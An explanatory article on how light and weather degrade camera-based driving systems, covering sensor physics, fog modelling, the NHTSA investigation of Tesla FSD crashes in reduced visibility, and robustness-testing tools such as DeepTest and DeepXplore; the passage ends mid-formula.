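# Camera-based driving in changing light and weather: automated testing from DeepTest onward, formal proofs and certification

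## What do light and weather change in what a driving camera sees?

Many cars can now steer, brake and keep to a lane with the help of cameras. Software turns each camera image into a driving decision, usually using a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Some makers add radar or lidar, which send out radio waves or laser light and measure what comes back. Others build camera-only systems. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) contrasts two robotaxi services in Austin, Texas. Waymo's cars combine cameras, lidar and radar, while Tesla's service, which started in June 2025, uses only cameras.

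A disturbance is a real change in light or weather that alters the camera image, such as night, glare, fog or rain. It may greatly change the pixel values that reach the software even when the road, the lane line and the correct steering angle stay the same. Researchers have spent about a decade looking for the errors these changes cause. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) used an early tool, DeepTest, to alter road images by computer and flag the resulting steering errors. Others have tried to prove mathematically that a network's output stays within limits when the light changes. Both approaches require an understanding of how a disturbance changes an image, beginning with its effects inside the camera.

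### From light to pixel values

Cameras are passive sensors, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), defines as devices that measure energy already present in the surroundings. A driving camera therefore depends on light from the sun, street lamps and headlights, whereas lidar and radar are active sensors that emit their own energy.

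A lens focuses that light on a sensor, a grid of light-sensitive cells. Each cell collects light during the exposure, a fraction of a second such as 1/125 or 1/30, and a circuit then amplifies the signal and converts it to a whole number, the pixel value. Yan, Bryson and Dansereau (2025), in *JOCA*, a paper on designing cameras for machine perception, write this as I = E × G × φ, where E is the exposure time, G the gain (the strength of the amplifier) and φ the light arriving at the cell. In a common 8-bit image, pixel values run from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a colour image has three per pixel, for red, green and blue. Light that would push a value past 255 is recorded as 255, an effect called clipping, so detail above that limit is permanently lost.

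The exposure has to fit the scene. In *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection*, Liu, Lian and colleagues (2019) simulated a car camera in thousands of computer-generated city scenes and trained networks to find the cars. They recorded the distance at which detection quality, a score that combines missed cars and false alarms, fell to one half. In bright scenes, the best of three exposures, 0.12 milliseconds, gave about 140 metres, while 12 milliseconds gave 125 metres and 0.012 milliseconds gave 100 metres. In dark scenes, the best exposure, 12 milliseconds, gave about 130 metres, and the other two gave 35 metres or less. Because the cars and sensor were simulated, the size of the drop matters more than the exact distances.

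Cameras set their exposure automatically, and the setting can be wrong for the scene. Liu and colleagues found that an algorithm using the whole picture often picks a short exposure to keep a bright sky from clipping, which leaves cars in the shade too dark. The setting can also lag behind a change in light. In the design by Yan and colleagues, each image determines the exposure of the next, so the first frame inside a tunnel still has the daylight setting.

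At night a camera can make up for missing light by lengthening the exposure or raising the gain, but both degrade the image. A longer exposure smears it, since a car at 30 metres per second travels 36 centimetres in 12 milliseconds. Higher gain amplifies the noise along with the signal. Some of that noise comes from light itself, which arrives as separate particles, photons, at random moments. *SEE* (2025), a paper on correcting images across a wide range of light, explains that the number of photons a sensor cell counts follows a Poisson distribution, whose typical fluctuation is the square root of the average. A cell that receives 10,000 photons on average is therefore off by about 100, or 1%, while one that receives 100 is off by about 10, or 10%, and amplification can't reduce that error. Low light also crowds the raw values into a narrow range, as *ILLRAW* (2026), a paper on finding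 objects in unprocessed sensor data, describes. A night image that software has brightened to look like day still holds less information than a day image.

### From pixel values to a steering angle

The neural network takes the pixel values as input. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. A popular activation function leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

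A toy neuron for finding the edge of a lane line could, for example, have two inputs, a pixel on the line with weight +1 and a neighbouring pixel on the road with weight −1, and a constant of −50. If the line has the value 230 and the road 120, the output is 230 − 120 − 50 = 60. If both pixels show road of the same brightness, the sum is −50, and because it is negative the output is zero. Neurons in a real network have many more inputs, and their weights are learned in training.

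Neurons are arranged in layers, each taking the outputs of the one before. Tian and colleagues explain that in a driving network the first layers detect edges and directions, deeper ones respond to objects such as stop signs and other cars, and the last gives the steering decision. Training sets the weights. The network computes a steering angle for a recorded image, a program compares it with the angle a human driver chose at that moment, and an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions the weights are fixed and suit the training images, but if nearly all of those came from clear days, nothing in training has constrained what the network will do in fog.

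The error is usually summarized as the mean squared error, which is the squared difference between the network's steering angle and the human's, averaged over all the images. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so errors of 1, 1 and 10 degrees give (1 + 1 + 100) / 3 = 34. Three errors of about 5.8 degrees also give 34, so the mean squared error doesn't show whether the network swerved violently once or was moderately off on every image.

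An end-to-end model maps camera images directly to a driving command such as a steering angle. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe the older, modular design, in which one module detects and classifies objects, another predicts where they will move over the next few seconds, a third plans a path, and a last one turns the path into steering, throttle and braking. When fog hides a pedestrian from a modular system, an engineer can check the list of detected objects and see that the pedestrian is missing. If the same fog makes an end-to-end model output a wrong steering angle, the engineer has no such list to check.

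The term "end-to-end" has broadened since DeepTest. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that many systems now called end-to-end keep internal maps, objects and predicted motions, and output a planned path rather than a steering angle. End-to-end systems all train their parts together to improve the final driving. The camera-to-steering networks in much of the testing literature are the narrow, early kind, so their failures are evidence about today's commercial systems only by analogy.

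### Brightness, contrast and fog as formulas

Waiting for bad weather is slow, so researchers imitate it with transformations, which are computed changes to an image that mimic a disturbance. Two of the simplest come from photo editing. The brightness shift adds a constant β to every pixel value p, giving p + β. The contrast gain multiplies every pixel value by a constant α, giving αp. In both cases, the software sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 255 to 255.

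With the road at 120 and the lane line at 230 again, the gap is 110. A shift of β = 100, the largest in DeepTest's range, would raise them to 220 and 330, but the 330 is clipped to 255, so the gap shrinks to 35. The toy neuron now computes 255 − 220 − 50 = −15 and outputs zero, so it no longer detects the line, although a person looking at the picture would still make it out. Subtracting 100 afterwards gives 120 and 155, which leaves the gap at 35. Without clipping, the shift would not have changed the gap or the neuron's output. The gap starts to shrink once β passes 25, because the line stays at 255 while the road's value keeps rising.

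Raising the contrast gain can have a worse effect. With α = 1.5 the road becomes 180 and the line 255, a gap of 75. Above about 2.1 both values reach 255 and the line merges with the road. DeepTest used gains up to 3.0. A gain below 1 has a milder effect. At α = 0.5 the values are 60 and 115, which are closer together but still distinct.

The sensor's signal is the product of exposure, gain and incoming light, so doubling any one of them doubles the raw value, much as α = 2 doubles a pixel value. Adding a constant is more like stray light spread over the whole picture, and Huamán notes in *Changing the contrast and brightness of an image!*, a tutorial for the image-processing library OpenCV, that a brightness shift can leave a slight veil. Neither match is exact, because cameras pass the signal through a non-linear response curve before storing it, and neither formula adds the photon noise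 of a dark scene.

Fog follows another rule, because its effect depends on distance. Droplets scatter away part of the light coming from an object and scatter daylight into the camera instead. The standard description is Koschmieder's law:

observed value = J·e^(−κd) + A·(1 − e^(−κd))

J is the pixel value the object would have in clear air, A is the brightness of the foggy air, d is the distance to the object and κ is the density of the fog. Papers on fog often write β for the density, but β is already used here for the brightness shift. The factor e^(−κd) is the share of the object's light that gets through the fog. It is also the share of contrast that remains between two objects at the same distance, because the air adds the same amount to both pixel values and this amount cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

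With κ = 0.03 per metre, an object 50 metres away keeps e^(−1.5), or about 22%, of its contrast. For the air, *Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception* (2025) uses a brightness of 220 in red and green and 235 in blue. Taking A = 220, the road and the lane line come out like this:

| Distance | Contrast kept | Road | Lane line | Gap |
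|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 100% | 120 | 230 | 110 |
| 10 m | 74% | 146 | 227 | 81 |
| 50 m | 22% | 198 | 222 | 24 |
| 100 m | 5% | 215 | 220 | 5 |

At any given distance, fog applies a contrast gain α and a brightness shift β. At 10 metres α is 0.74 and β is 57, and at 50 metres α is 0.22 and β is 171. Because these values change with distance, no single pair fits the whole image. Fog barely changes the road near the bumper but obscures the car ahead, whereas uniform brightening affects both equally.

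Meteorological visibility is the distance at which 5% of the light still gets through, roughly 3/κ, where κ is the fog's density per metre. *FogDrive* (2026), a dataset of synthetic fog for driving, uses densities of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.018 per metre for visibilities of 50, 100 and 165 metres. Weather services speak of fog once visibility drops below a kilometre (*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, 2026), which corresponds to a κ of about 0.003.

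The law is harder to apply than a brightness shift because it needs the distance to whatever each pixel shows, which an ordinary photograph does not record. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017), which added fog to real street scenes, therefore needed a map of how much light gets through at every pixel. *FogDrive* takes the distances from a driving simulator. *Simulating Refractive Distortions* assumes that distance grows evenly from the bottom of the image to the top, up to 160 metres, which suits an empty flat road better than a street with a lorry in it. All three assume fog of equal density everywhere, though *Simulating Refractive Distortions* also offers a patchy variant.

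Other disturbances have no formula this compact. At night, images are noisier and blurrier, and headlights leave most of the scene dark. A low sun can raise pixel values to 255 in part of the image while those in the shadows fall towards zero. Wet roads reflect lamps and sky, which makes the painted lines harder to pick out. A drop on the lens distorts and blurs one patch of the image, and the patch stays in the same place as the scene moves.

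In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested five object detectors on images from 972 simulated approaches to a stop sign, varying cloud, rain, fog and the position of the sun. In some approaches, an obstacle was partly in the way. Dense fog and a low sun, including a sun below the horizon, hurt detection most. The detectors were trained on general photographs rather than driving scenes, and the sign was the only target, so the ranking may not carry over to lane keeping. A small number of drives with a real car showed similar degradation.

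### Recorded images, moving cars and intended conditions

Researchers can test a driving network on such images offline or in a closed loop. An offline test runs the network on recorded images, so its output does not affect the next image. In a closed-loop test, the network drives a simulated or real car, so each command changes what the camera sees next. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, but call closed-loop testing "online testing".

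The difference between offline and closed-loop tests matters because, when a network is driving, its steering affects the next image. In an offline test, a human was driving when the camera recorded the images, so every frame shows the car where it should be, however wrong the network's previous answer was. In a closed loop, a car that points 1 degree away from its lane's direction at 20 metres per second moves 35 centimetres sideways in one second, and the camera then records the road from that new position. Guan and colleagues describe how this can affect a network that has learned by imitating human drivers: once it strays, it meets views that were rare in its training data, and its errors build on each other. But a wrong angle on a single frame may have no effect if the following frames bring the wheel back.

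Whether a failure counts against a system also depends on its operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, light and weather in which its maker designed it to work. A domain might be limited to motorways by day with at least 100 metres of visibility. Under Koschmieder's law, that visibility limit corresponds to fog with κ no greater than 0.03. A limit such as "no heavy rain" can't be converted in this way, so it is harder to test.

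The conditions also compound each other. Vassilev and colleagues calculate that a car travelling at 30 miles per hour, with one second to react, needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet. A camera-only car therefore has to detect a stopped vehicle from about twice as far away on a wet road, and in fog with 100 metres of visibility, only about a fifth of the contrast is left at 51 metres.

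## How have camera-based cars failed in poor light and weather?

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S drove under the trailer of a lorry crossing a highway in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was steering. Tesla said that neither the driver nor Autopilot had noticed the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. Clipping, where bright areas all reach the sensor's maximum value, is one way this can happen. The crash is weak evidence about cameras alone, though, because the car also had radar, and US accident investigators blamed the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's overreliance on the automation.

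Better evidence about camera-only systems comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that investigates vehicle defects and can order recalls. Since 2024 it has been investigating Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Tesla system that steers, brakes and responds to traffic signals while the driver supervises.

### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

Four crashes prompted NHTSA to open a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD on 17 October 2024. In one, a 2021 Model Y killed a pedestrian. The other three involved Model 3 cars, and one report alleged an injury, according to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. On 18 March 2026 the agency raised the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002), the last step before it either closes a case or pushes for a recall, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document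 in FSD crash probe* (2026).

NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation and opened an engineering analysis, publishing a summary of each under the title *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The estimated number of vehicles covered rose from 2,410,002 to 3,203,754. Both summaries list nine crashes, and NHTSA planned to examine six more recent incidents.

News reports differ on the deaths and injuries in the nine crashes. Electrek lists one death and one injury, while FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, which relies on Reuters, lists one deadly crash and two others with injuries. NHTSA's own table lists one fatal crash with one death, and two injury crashes with one injured person. The table would be consistent if NHTSA had also counted the fatal crash as an injury crash, but the agency does not explain its figures.

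The investigation centres on what Tesla calls degradation detection, software that should recognise when the cameras can no longer work properly and alert the driver. Tesla introduced the software as it began to drop radar in mid-2021. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

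The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation software the next day. Tesla's own analysis concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and its concerns extended to the updated version.

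These numbers don't give a crash rate. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying FSD crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. The 3.2 million figure counts cars, not miles driven with FSD in fog, and human drivers crash in fog too. The investigation also doesn't cover all bad weather. NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car cannot clear by itself, and notes that wipers and headlights may be enough in ordinary rain and darkness, so an FSD crash on a clear, dark road would not necessarily count.

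### The "Radar Saves Us" document

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The fourth concerns a document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had submitted during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA wrote that the document appeared particularly relevant to changes in the degradation software and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system. It asked for the emails, meeting notes, technical reports and test records behind the document, and for an explanation of how the document relates to any design changes.

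The document is not public. Electrek argues that it "almost certainly" contains a Tesla analysis showing that radar catches situations that cameras miss. That is a guess from the title, though NHTSA's description makes it a reasonable one. Such an analysis would not by itself show whether radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

In the same letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for a technical description of "direct photon-counting", the test results and a list of the cars that have it. Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that it had developed this method and that it would eliminate the degradation that glare causes. If the term means that the network reads the sensor's raw values before the camera processes them into a picture, the method could keep detail that this processing discards. It could not recover detail where the light was too bright for a sensor cell to record.

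Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. A week earlier, it asked for six more weeks to answer eight of the requests, including the one about "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September. The public may learn little from the replies. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that Tesla claimed confidentiality for the whole of an earlier reply, so no public version exists. In March 2026, Tesla sought the same protection for marked data on eight crash reports in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026).

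The investigation was still open in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). By early December there was no sign of a public decision to seek a recall or close the case.

### Failing to see and failing to warn

A car can fail in two ways when its camera is dazzled or fogged. In a perception failure, the software misses a hazard or misidentifies it. In a warning failure, the system does not detect that its cameras are degraded, or detects it but does not alert the driver in time. The defect NHTSA alleges is a warning failure, so a recall could improve the alerts without making the cameras any harder to dazzle.

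The distinction matters because FSD relies on the driver as its backup. A driver who knows that the car has stopped detecting the vehicle ahead can brake, but one who has had no warning may assume that the car is still in control.

How early the warning must come depends on speed and grip. Vassilev and colleagues, in their study of stop-sign detection, add the distance covered during the reaction time to the braking distance:

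stopping distance = s·r/3.6 + s²/(250·f)

In this formula, s is the speed in kilometres per hour, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyre and road. With a one-second reaction time and f = 0.75 for dry asphalt and 0.25 for wet, it gives their 26 and 51 metres at 48 km/h (30 miles per hour). At 105 km/h, a typical American motorway speed, it gives 88 metres on a dry road and 206 on a wet one. At that speed the car covers those distances in about 3 and 7 seconds, so an alert two seconds before it reaches a stationary obstacle is too late on either surface.

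Even these times are optimistic. Vassilev and colleagues call the stop "comfortable", but friction of 0.75 implies braking at about three quarters of the acceleration of gravity, which is close to an emergency stop. They also cite reaction times of up to eight seconds when an automated system disengages, and in eight seconds a car at 48 km/h travels 107 metres.

Earlier alerts also mean more false alerts. A degradation detector typically computes a score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cars make 1,000 drives through harmless haze and 10 into blinding glare. A low threshold might catch all 10 dangerous drives but also raise an alert on 200 harmless ones. About 95% of the alerts would then be false, and drivers would learn to ignore them. A high threshold might cut the false alerts to 5 but miss 4 of the 10 dangerous drives. NHTSA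 has asked Tesla for these counts and thresholds for two versions of its detection software, and for any changes since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility.

The alert also has to get the driver's attention. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA wants to know why and whether Tesla tested the effect on drivers. NHTSA is also examining what drivers expect. It asked Tesla to account for 15 public statements, including a claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Elon Musk's statement that it "can operate in all conditions", which he made in reply to a post with a video that described FSD's struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. These statements suggest a much wider operational design domain than the one in which the cameras work reliably. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the actual limits, including the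 greatest distance at which FSD detects objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on, which would have left him unable to respond to an alert. Digital Trends notes that investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, and that nobody had shown that the darkness or the flashing lights at the scene had confused the cameras. It also describes a driver who said that FSD had failed to slow for a railway crossing in fog while a train was passing. If that account is right, the system's perception failed and the driver, who was alert, swerved at the last moment, so the incident would not be counted among crashes.

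In May 2026 the Model Y became the first car to meet a new pass/fail benchmark in NHTSA's consumer testing programme, according to CollisionWeek's *Tesla Model Y First to Pass NHTSA’s New ADAS Pass/Fail Tests* (2026). The four new tests cover automatic braking for pedestrians, lane keeping, blind-spot warning and blind-spot intervention. None of them checks whether FSD detects that fog or glare has degraded its cameras and alerts the driver, so the Model Y can pass all four and still be part of the investigation.

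### Five detectors and one stop sign

Crash files rarely show how much a camera's view had deteriorated, and no two crashes differ only in the amount of fog. Simulation lets researchers change one condition at a time. Vassilev and colleagues, most of them at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), used it to test whether software recognises a stop sign in time for the car to stop.

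The researchers run five detectors on every image, and each gives a probability that a stop sign is present. They set any value below 0.20 to zero and then average the five. If the detectors give 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.15 and 0, the fourth value becomes zero and the average is 0.48. They compare this average with a chosen threshold at each distance from the sign. They count a car as safe if the average reaches the threshold while the sign is still further away than the stopping distance. At 48 km/h, recognising the sign at 40 metres is therefore a failure on a wet road but a pass on a dry one.

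Bad conditions lowered the detectors' performance more at greater distances from the sign, which is especially dangerous on wet roads, where cars take longer to stop. The detectors were also less consistent when signs were partly hidden, and performance fell further when this happened in bad weather.

The researchers also calculate the spread of the five probabilities as a rough measure of the detectors' uncertainty. In the example above the spread is large, with a standard deviation of about 0.4, and a car could slow down in response. But if the fog is so thick that all five detectors output zero, the spread is also zero, even though there may be a sign the detectors missed. Such a shared mistake is more likely because all five were trained on the same photographs.

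Averaging the five detectors' results is a further limitation, since a production car may not run all five together. One good detector could recognise a sign early while four weak ones pull the average below the threshold. The researchers say that their thresholds suit this scenario and are not a general safety benchmark. The study is better evidence about which conditions do the most harm than about how any particular car would perform.

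### A driving model in artificial fog

Besides recognizing single objects such as stop signs, a car has to plan a path from everything in view. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested this planning in Alpamayo R1, a vision-language-action model, meaning a neural network that takes in camera images and produces both text and driving actions. For each scene, the model plans the car's path over the next 6.4 seconds as 64 points and writes a short explanation, such as that the car is slowing down because the vehicle ahead is braking.

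They took 1,996 recorded scenes and degraded their images in eight ways. Four added random noise of increasing strength, two multiplied the pixel values by 0.4 or 1.6, and two added artificial fog. They then measured the average distance between the points of the planned path and those of the path the recorded car took. On the original images this error was 2.00 metres. Assuming that the car would continue straight ahead at the same speed gave an error of 6.32 metres.

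| Change to the images | Average error | Plans that moved by more than "5 m" | Explanations that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 2.06 m | 18.1% | 16.9% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 m | 47.3% | 33.8% |
| Pixel values × 1.6 | 2.06 m | 34.7% | 31.9% |
| Pixel values × 0.4 | 2.06 m | 51.7% | 39.0% |
| Strongest noise | 2.30 m | 70.6% | 52.7% |

Heavy fog added only 9 centimetres to the average error, but nearly half of the model's plans moved noticeably from its plans for the same scenes in clear air. The average error can miss these shifts because it measures each plan's distance from the recorded car's path. If that car kept to the middle of the lane, a plan 1 metre to its left and a plan 1 metre to its right have the same error, yet they are 2 metres apart.

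The "5 m" in the table combines the gaps at all 64 points. Priyadershi and Frtunikj square each gap, add the squares and take the square root, so a constant gap of 1 metre counts as 8, and their threshold of 5 corresponds to a constant gap of about 0.6 metres. Some of the gap may also lie along the road, which means a different speed, and a plan that slows down in fog may be the better one. The table shows that fog makes the plans unstable, but not how many of them would have caused a crash.

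The two fog settings, 0.3 and 0.7, are only roughly calibrated. They are meant to represent visibilities of about 500 and 100 metres, which differ by a factor of 5. If the settings were fog densities in Koschmieder's law, the visibilities would differ by a factor of about 2.3.

When degradation changed the wording of the explanation, even by one word, the plan moved by an average of 21.8 on the researchers' scale, compared with 4.1 when the wording stayed the same. These averages correspond to constant gaps of about 2.7 and 0.5 metres between the original and changed plans. In one kind of change, the explanation switched from keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead to keeping to the lane because the road was clear.

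Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that a car could monitor its explanations for such changes, which would address the warning failure at the centre of the NHTSA case. But their measure compares the explanation for a degraded image with the one for the original, and a car already in fog has no clear image of the same moment. A practical monitor would need another reference, such as the explanations from a few seconds earlier, but those would also change with the traffic. Their tests were also offline, so drift in the planned path in fog did not affect the car's movement.

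## How does DeepTest work, and what did it find?

Tian and colleagues described DeepTest in 2017, nine years before the fog tests on Alpamayo R1. The conference version, *DeepTest* (2018), came out on 27 May at ICSE, a software engineering conference. Yuchi Tian and Baishakhi Ray worked at the University of Virginia, and Kexin Pei and Suman Jana at Columbia University.

DeepTest treats a wrong steering angle much as programmers treat a bug. Automatic bug-finding requires a supply of inputs, a measure of how much of the program those inputs have exercised, and a test oracle, the rule that decides whether an output is wrong. DeepTest's inputs are altered road images, its measure is neuron coverage, and its oracle is a tolerance around the angle a human driver chose. All of its tests are offline, so the resulting angles never steered a car.

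### What DeepTest took from DeepXplore

Pei and Jana had recently worked on a related tool. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, started from a problem with code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. A neural network runs much the same lines for every image, and only the numbers passing through them differ. In their experiments, ten randomly chosen inputs ran every line of code behind each network, yet activated no more than 34% of the neurons. They proposed measuring neurons instead:

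neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input) / (all neurons)

If a picture of a red car activates five of the eight neurons in a small network, coverage is 62.5%. Another picture raises coverage only if it activates at least one of the other three.

To detect errors without labeled images, Pei and colleagues compared several networks trained for the same task. If two steer left and one steers right on the same image, at least one is wrong. The method misses any error that all the networks share.

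DeepXplore creates such disagreements by changing an image step by step. For networks that sort images into classes, it tries to increase this sum:

Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ₁·F_j(x)[c] + λ₂·f_n(x)

F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c, the class on which all the networks agreed for the original image. The goal is to change the answer of one network, j, and Σ adds up the probabilities from the others. f_n(x) is the output of a neuron that no test has yet activated, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. The tool calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the whole expression, adjusts the pixels accordingly, and repeats. Constraints keep the image plausible, for example by allowing only lighting changes or only small black rectangles that imitate dirt on the lens.

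Pei and colleagues tried this on 15 networks, including some for driving and some for detecting malware. On average, the tool took about a second on a laptop to find an input that exposed an error. In their opening example, a steering network based on Nvidia's DAVE-2 design steers left on a recorded image but right, towards a guard rail, on a slightly darker copy.

The step-by-step search needs a formula that links each pixel to the disturbance, and Pei and colleagues note that such formulas are hard to obtain for rain or snow. DeepTest avoids this problem by applying ready-made edits and checking their effects afterwards. It still uses neuron coverage, but it tests one network at a time and compares its output with a human driver's steering instead of with other networks' outputs.

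### Three networks from a public contest

The networks came from a contest that Udacity, an online education company, ran in 2016. Contestants had to predict a human driver's steering angle from camera images. *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction* (Oinar and Kim, 2022) reviews several of the entries and reports that Udacity ranked them by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and actual angles. The winner, Komanda, had an RMSE of 0.0512 on the private part of the test data. DeepTest supported only networks built on Keras, a programming library, so Tian and colleagues used the entries in second, third and sixth place.

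Rambo, the runner-up, converts the images to greyscale, subtracts each frame from the next, and passes only two successive differences to three convolutional networks, which slide the same small set of weights across the whole picture. A final layer merges their outputs. Chauffeur, in third place, uses one convolutional network to extract features from each image and a second network, which has a memory, to turn the features of the last 100 images into a steering angle. Epoch, in sixth place, is a single convolutional network that processes one image at a time. Its makers had not published its trained weights, so Tian and colleagues trained it from the makers' instructions. Chauffeur has about 1,900 neurons, Epoch 2,500 and Rambo 18,900.

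The contest's test recording has 5,614 frames, all showing sunny weather (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*). Tian and colleagues used these frames and another recording from the same contest. Any fog or rain in the sunny frames had to be added by image editing.

### Nine ways to alter an image

DeepTest has nine transformations. Seven of them have ten settings each:

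| Transformation | Effect | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness shift | Adds β to every pixel value | β from 10 to 100 |
| Contrast gain | Multiplies every pixel value by α | α from 1.2 to 3.0 |
| Blur | Smooths neighbouring pixels | Ten filters |
| Translation | Moves the picture sideways and down | 10 to 100 pixels each way |
| Scaling | Enlarges the picture | 1.5 to 6 times |
| Shear | Slants the picture sideways | Factors from −1.0 to −0.1 |
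| Rotation | Turns the picture | 3 to 30 degrees |
| Fog | Combines Photoshop filters | No range given |
| Rain | Combines Photoshop filters | No range given |

Translation, scaling, shear and rotation imitate a camera that has shifted or tilted, or objects that have moved. For fog and rain, Tian and colleagues combined filters from Adobe Photoshop. They give no fog density, so readers can't use Koschmieder's law to convert the fog into a visibility in metres.

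DeepTest's light settings only raise brightness and contrast, so they don't cover dusk, tunnels or underexposed frames, although DeepXplore's guard-rail error appeared on a darker image. They also don't reproduce the effect of fog, which lowers contrast. Even the mildest contrast setting, a gain of 1.2, clips a lane line with a pixel value of 230, because the result would be 276 and the maximum is 255.

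Scaling has a different weakness, visible in ARiSE-Lab's *DeepTest*, the code the researchers released. The combined-search scripts enlarge the picture, but the preparation steps for Chauffeur and Rambo then resize it to a fixed format, which almost completely undoes the enlargement. Epoch's preparation first cuts off the top 200 rows, which make up a smaller share of an enlarged picture, so Epoch does receive a different view. The published results fit this explanation. Scaling alone raised neuron coverage by 93% in Epoch but by 4% or less in every part of Chauffeur and Rambo, and it led to flagged errors only in Epoch.

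### Searching for combinations

Trying the settings one at a time is easy. Tian and colleagues did it with 1,000 images, which at 7 transformations and 10 settings gave 70,000 new ones. Combinations are harder, because 70 settings make 4,900 ordered pairs and 343,000 triples for every seed image. DeepTest therefore uses a greedy search, which keeps any change that helps immediately and doesn't plan further ahead:

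1. The tool takes an image from a stack, which at the start holds only the seed images.
2. It picks two transformations and a random setting for each. One comes from a queue of transformations that have already raised coverage for this image, if there are any. The other is random.
3. It applies both to the image and runs the network on the result.
4. If the new image activates a neuron that no earlier image activated, the tool saves the image, adds both transformations to the queue and puts the new image on the stack.
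5. If not, it records a failure and tries another pair. After a fixed number of failures, ten in the released code, it moves on to the next image.

DeepTest later uses every saved image as a starting point for more edits, so a picture can carry two edits, then four, then six. The algorithm sets no limit on the total distortion.

The search also depends on how the tool defines activation. It rescales the outputs of each layer to run from 0 to 1, then counts a neuron as active if its rescaled output exceeds a threshold, which Tian and colleagues set at 0.2. Suppose three neurons in a layer output 0, 1 and 10. Rescaled, they are 0, 0.1 and 1, so the middle one is inactive. If an edit lowers the strongest output from 10 to 4, the middle neuron's rescaled value rises to 0.25 and the tool counts it as newly activated, even though its original output is still 1.

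Starting from 100 seed images, the search raised coverage further than 7,000 images with a single transformation each:

| Network | Seed images only | 7,000 single transformations | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur (image part) | 46% | 75% | 88% |
| Epoch | 25% | 41% | 51% |
| Rambo, part 1 | 44% | 57% | 64% |
| Rambo, part 2 | 30% | 58% | 70% |
| Rambo, part 3 | 97% | 97% | 98% |

DeepTest needed only 254 images for Chauffeur, 221 for Epoch and 864 for Rambo. Tian and colleagues put the gain in neuron coverage over the seed images at around 100%. The individual gains range from 1% to 134% and average 75%, or 94% without the part of Rambo that had almost no neurons left to activate. These figures don't show whether higher coverage exposes more failures.

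The released search scripts differ slightly from the published method. Their settings include some darkening (β from −21 to 20) and some loss of contrast (α from 0.1 to 1.9), so the guided search did cover the directions missing from the table of transformations, though with small brightness shifts. The script for Chauffeur applies the second transformation to the unedited picture, so each step makes one edit instead of two.

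The script for Rambo has a more serious quirk: it applies a slightly different setting to each of the three consecutive frames that Rambo needs. If the contrast gains are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, a road pixel that stays at 120 in the recording becomes 120, 132 and 144. Rambo's only input is the difference between frames, so it receives a flicker that was not in the recording. With rotation, the picture would turn by one degree per frame. If Tian and colleagues used these scripts for their published results, some of Rambo's errors in the guided search may come from these artificial changes between frames.

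### When does an output count as an error?

Tian and colleagues first considered a strict metamorphic relation, under which the network must give the same angle before and after the edit. But several slightly different angles are usually safe for the same stretch of road, and a strict rule would flag harmless differences. They settled on a tolerance. DeepTest flags an output when

(human angle − network's angle on the altered image)² > λ · MSE

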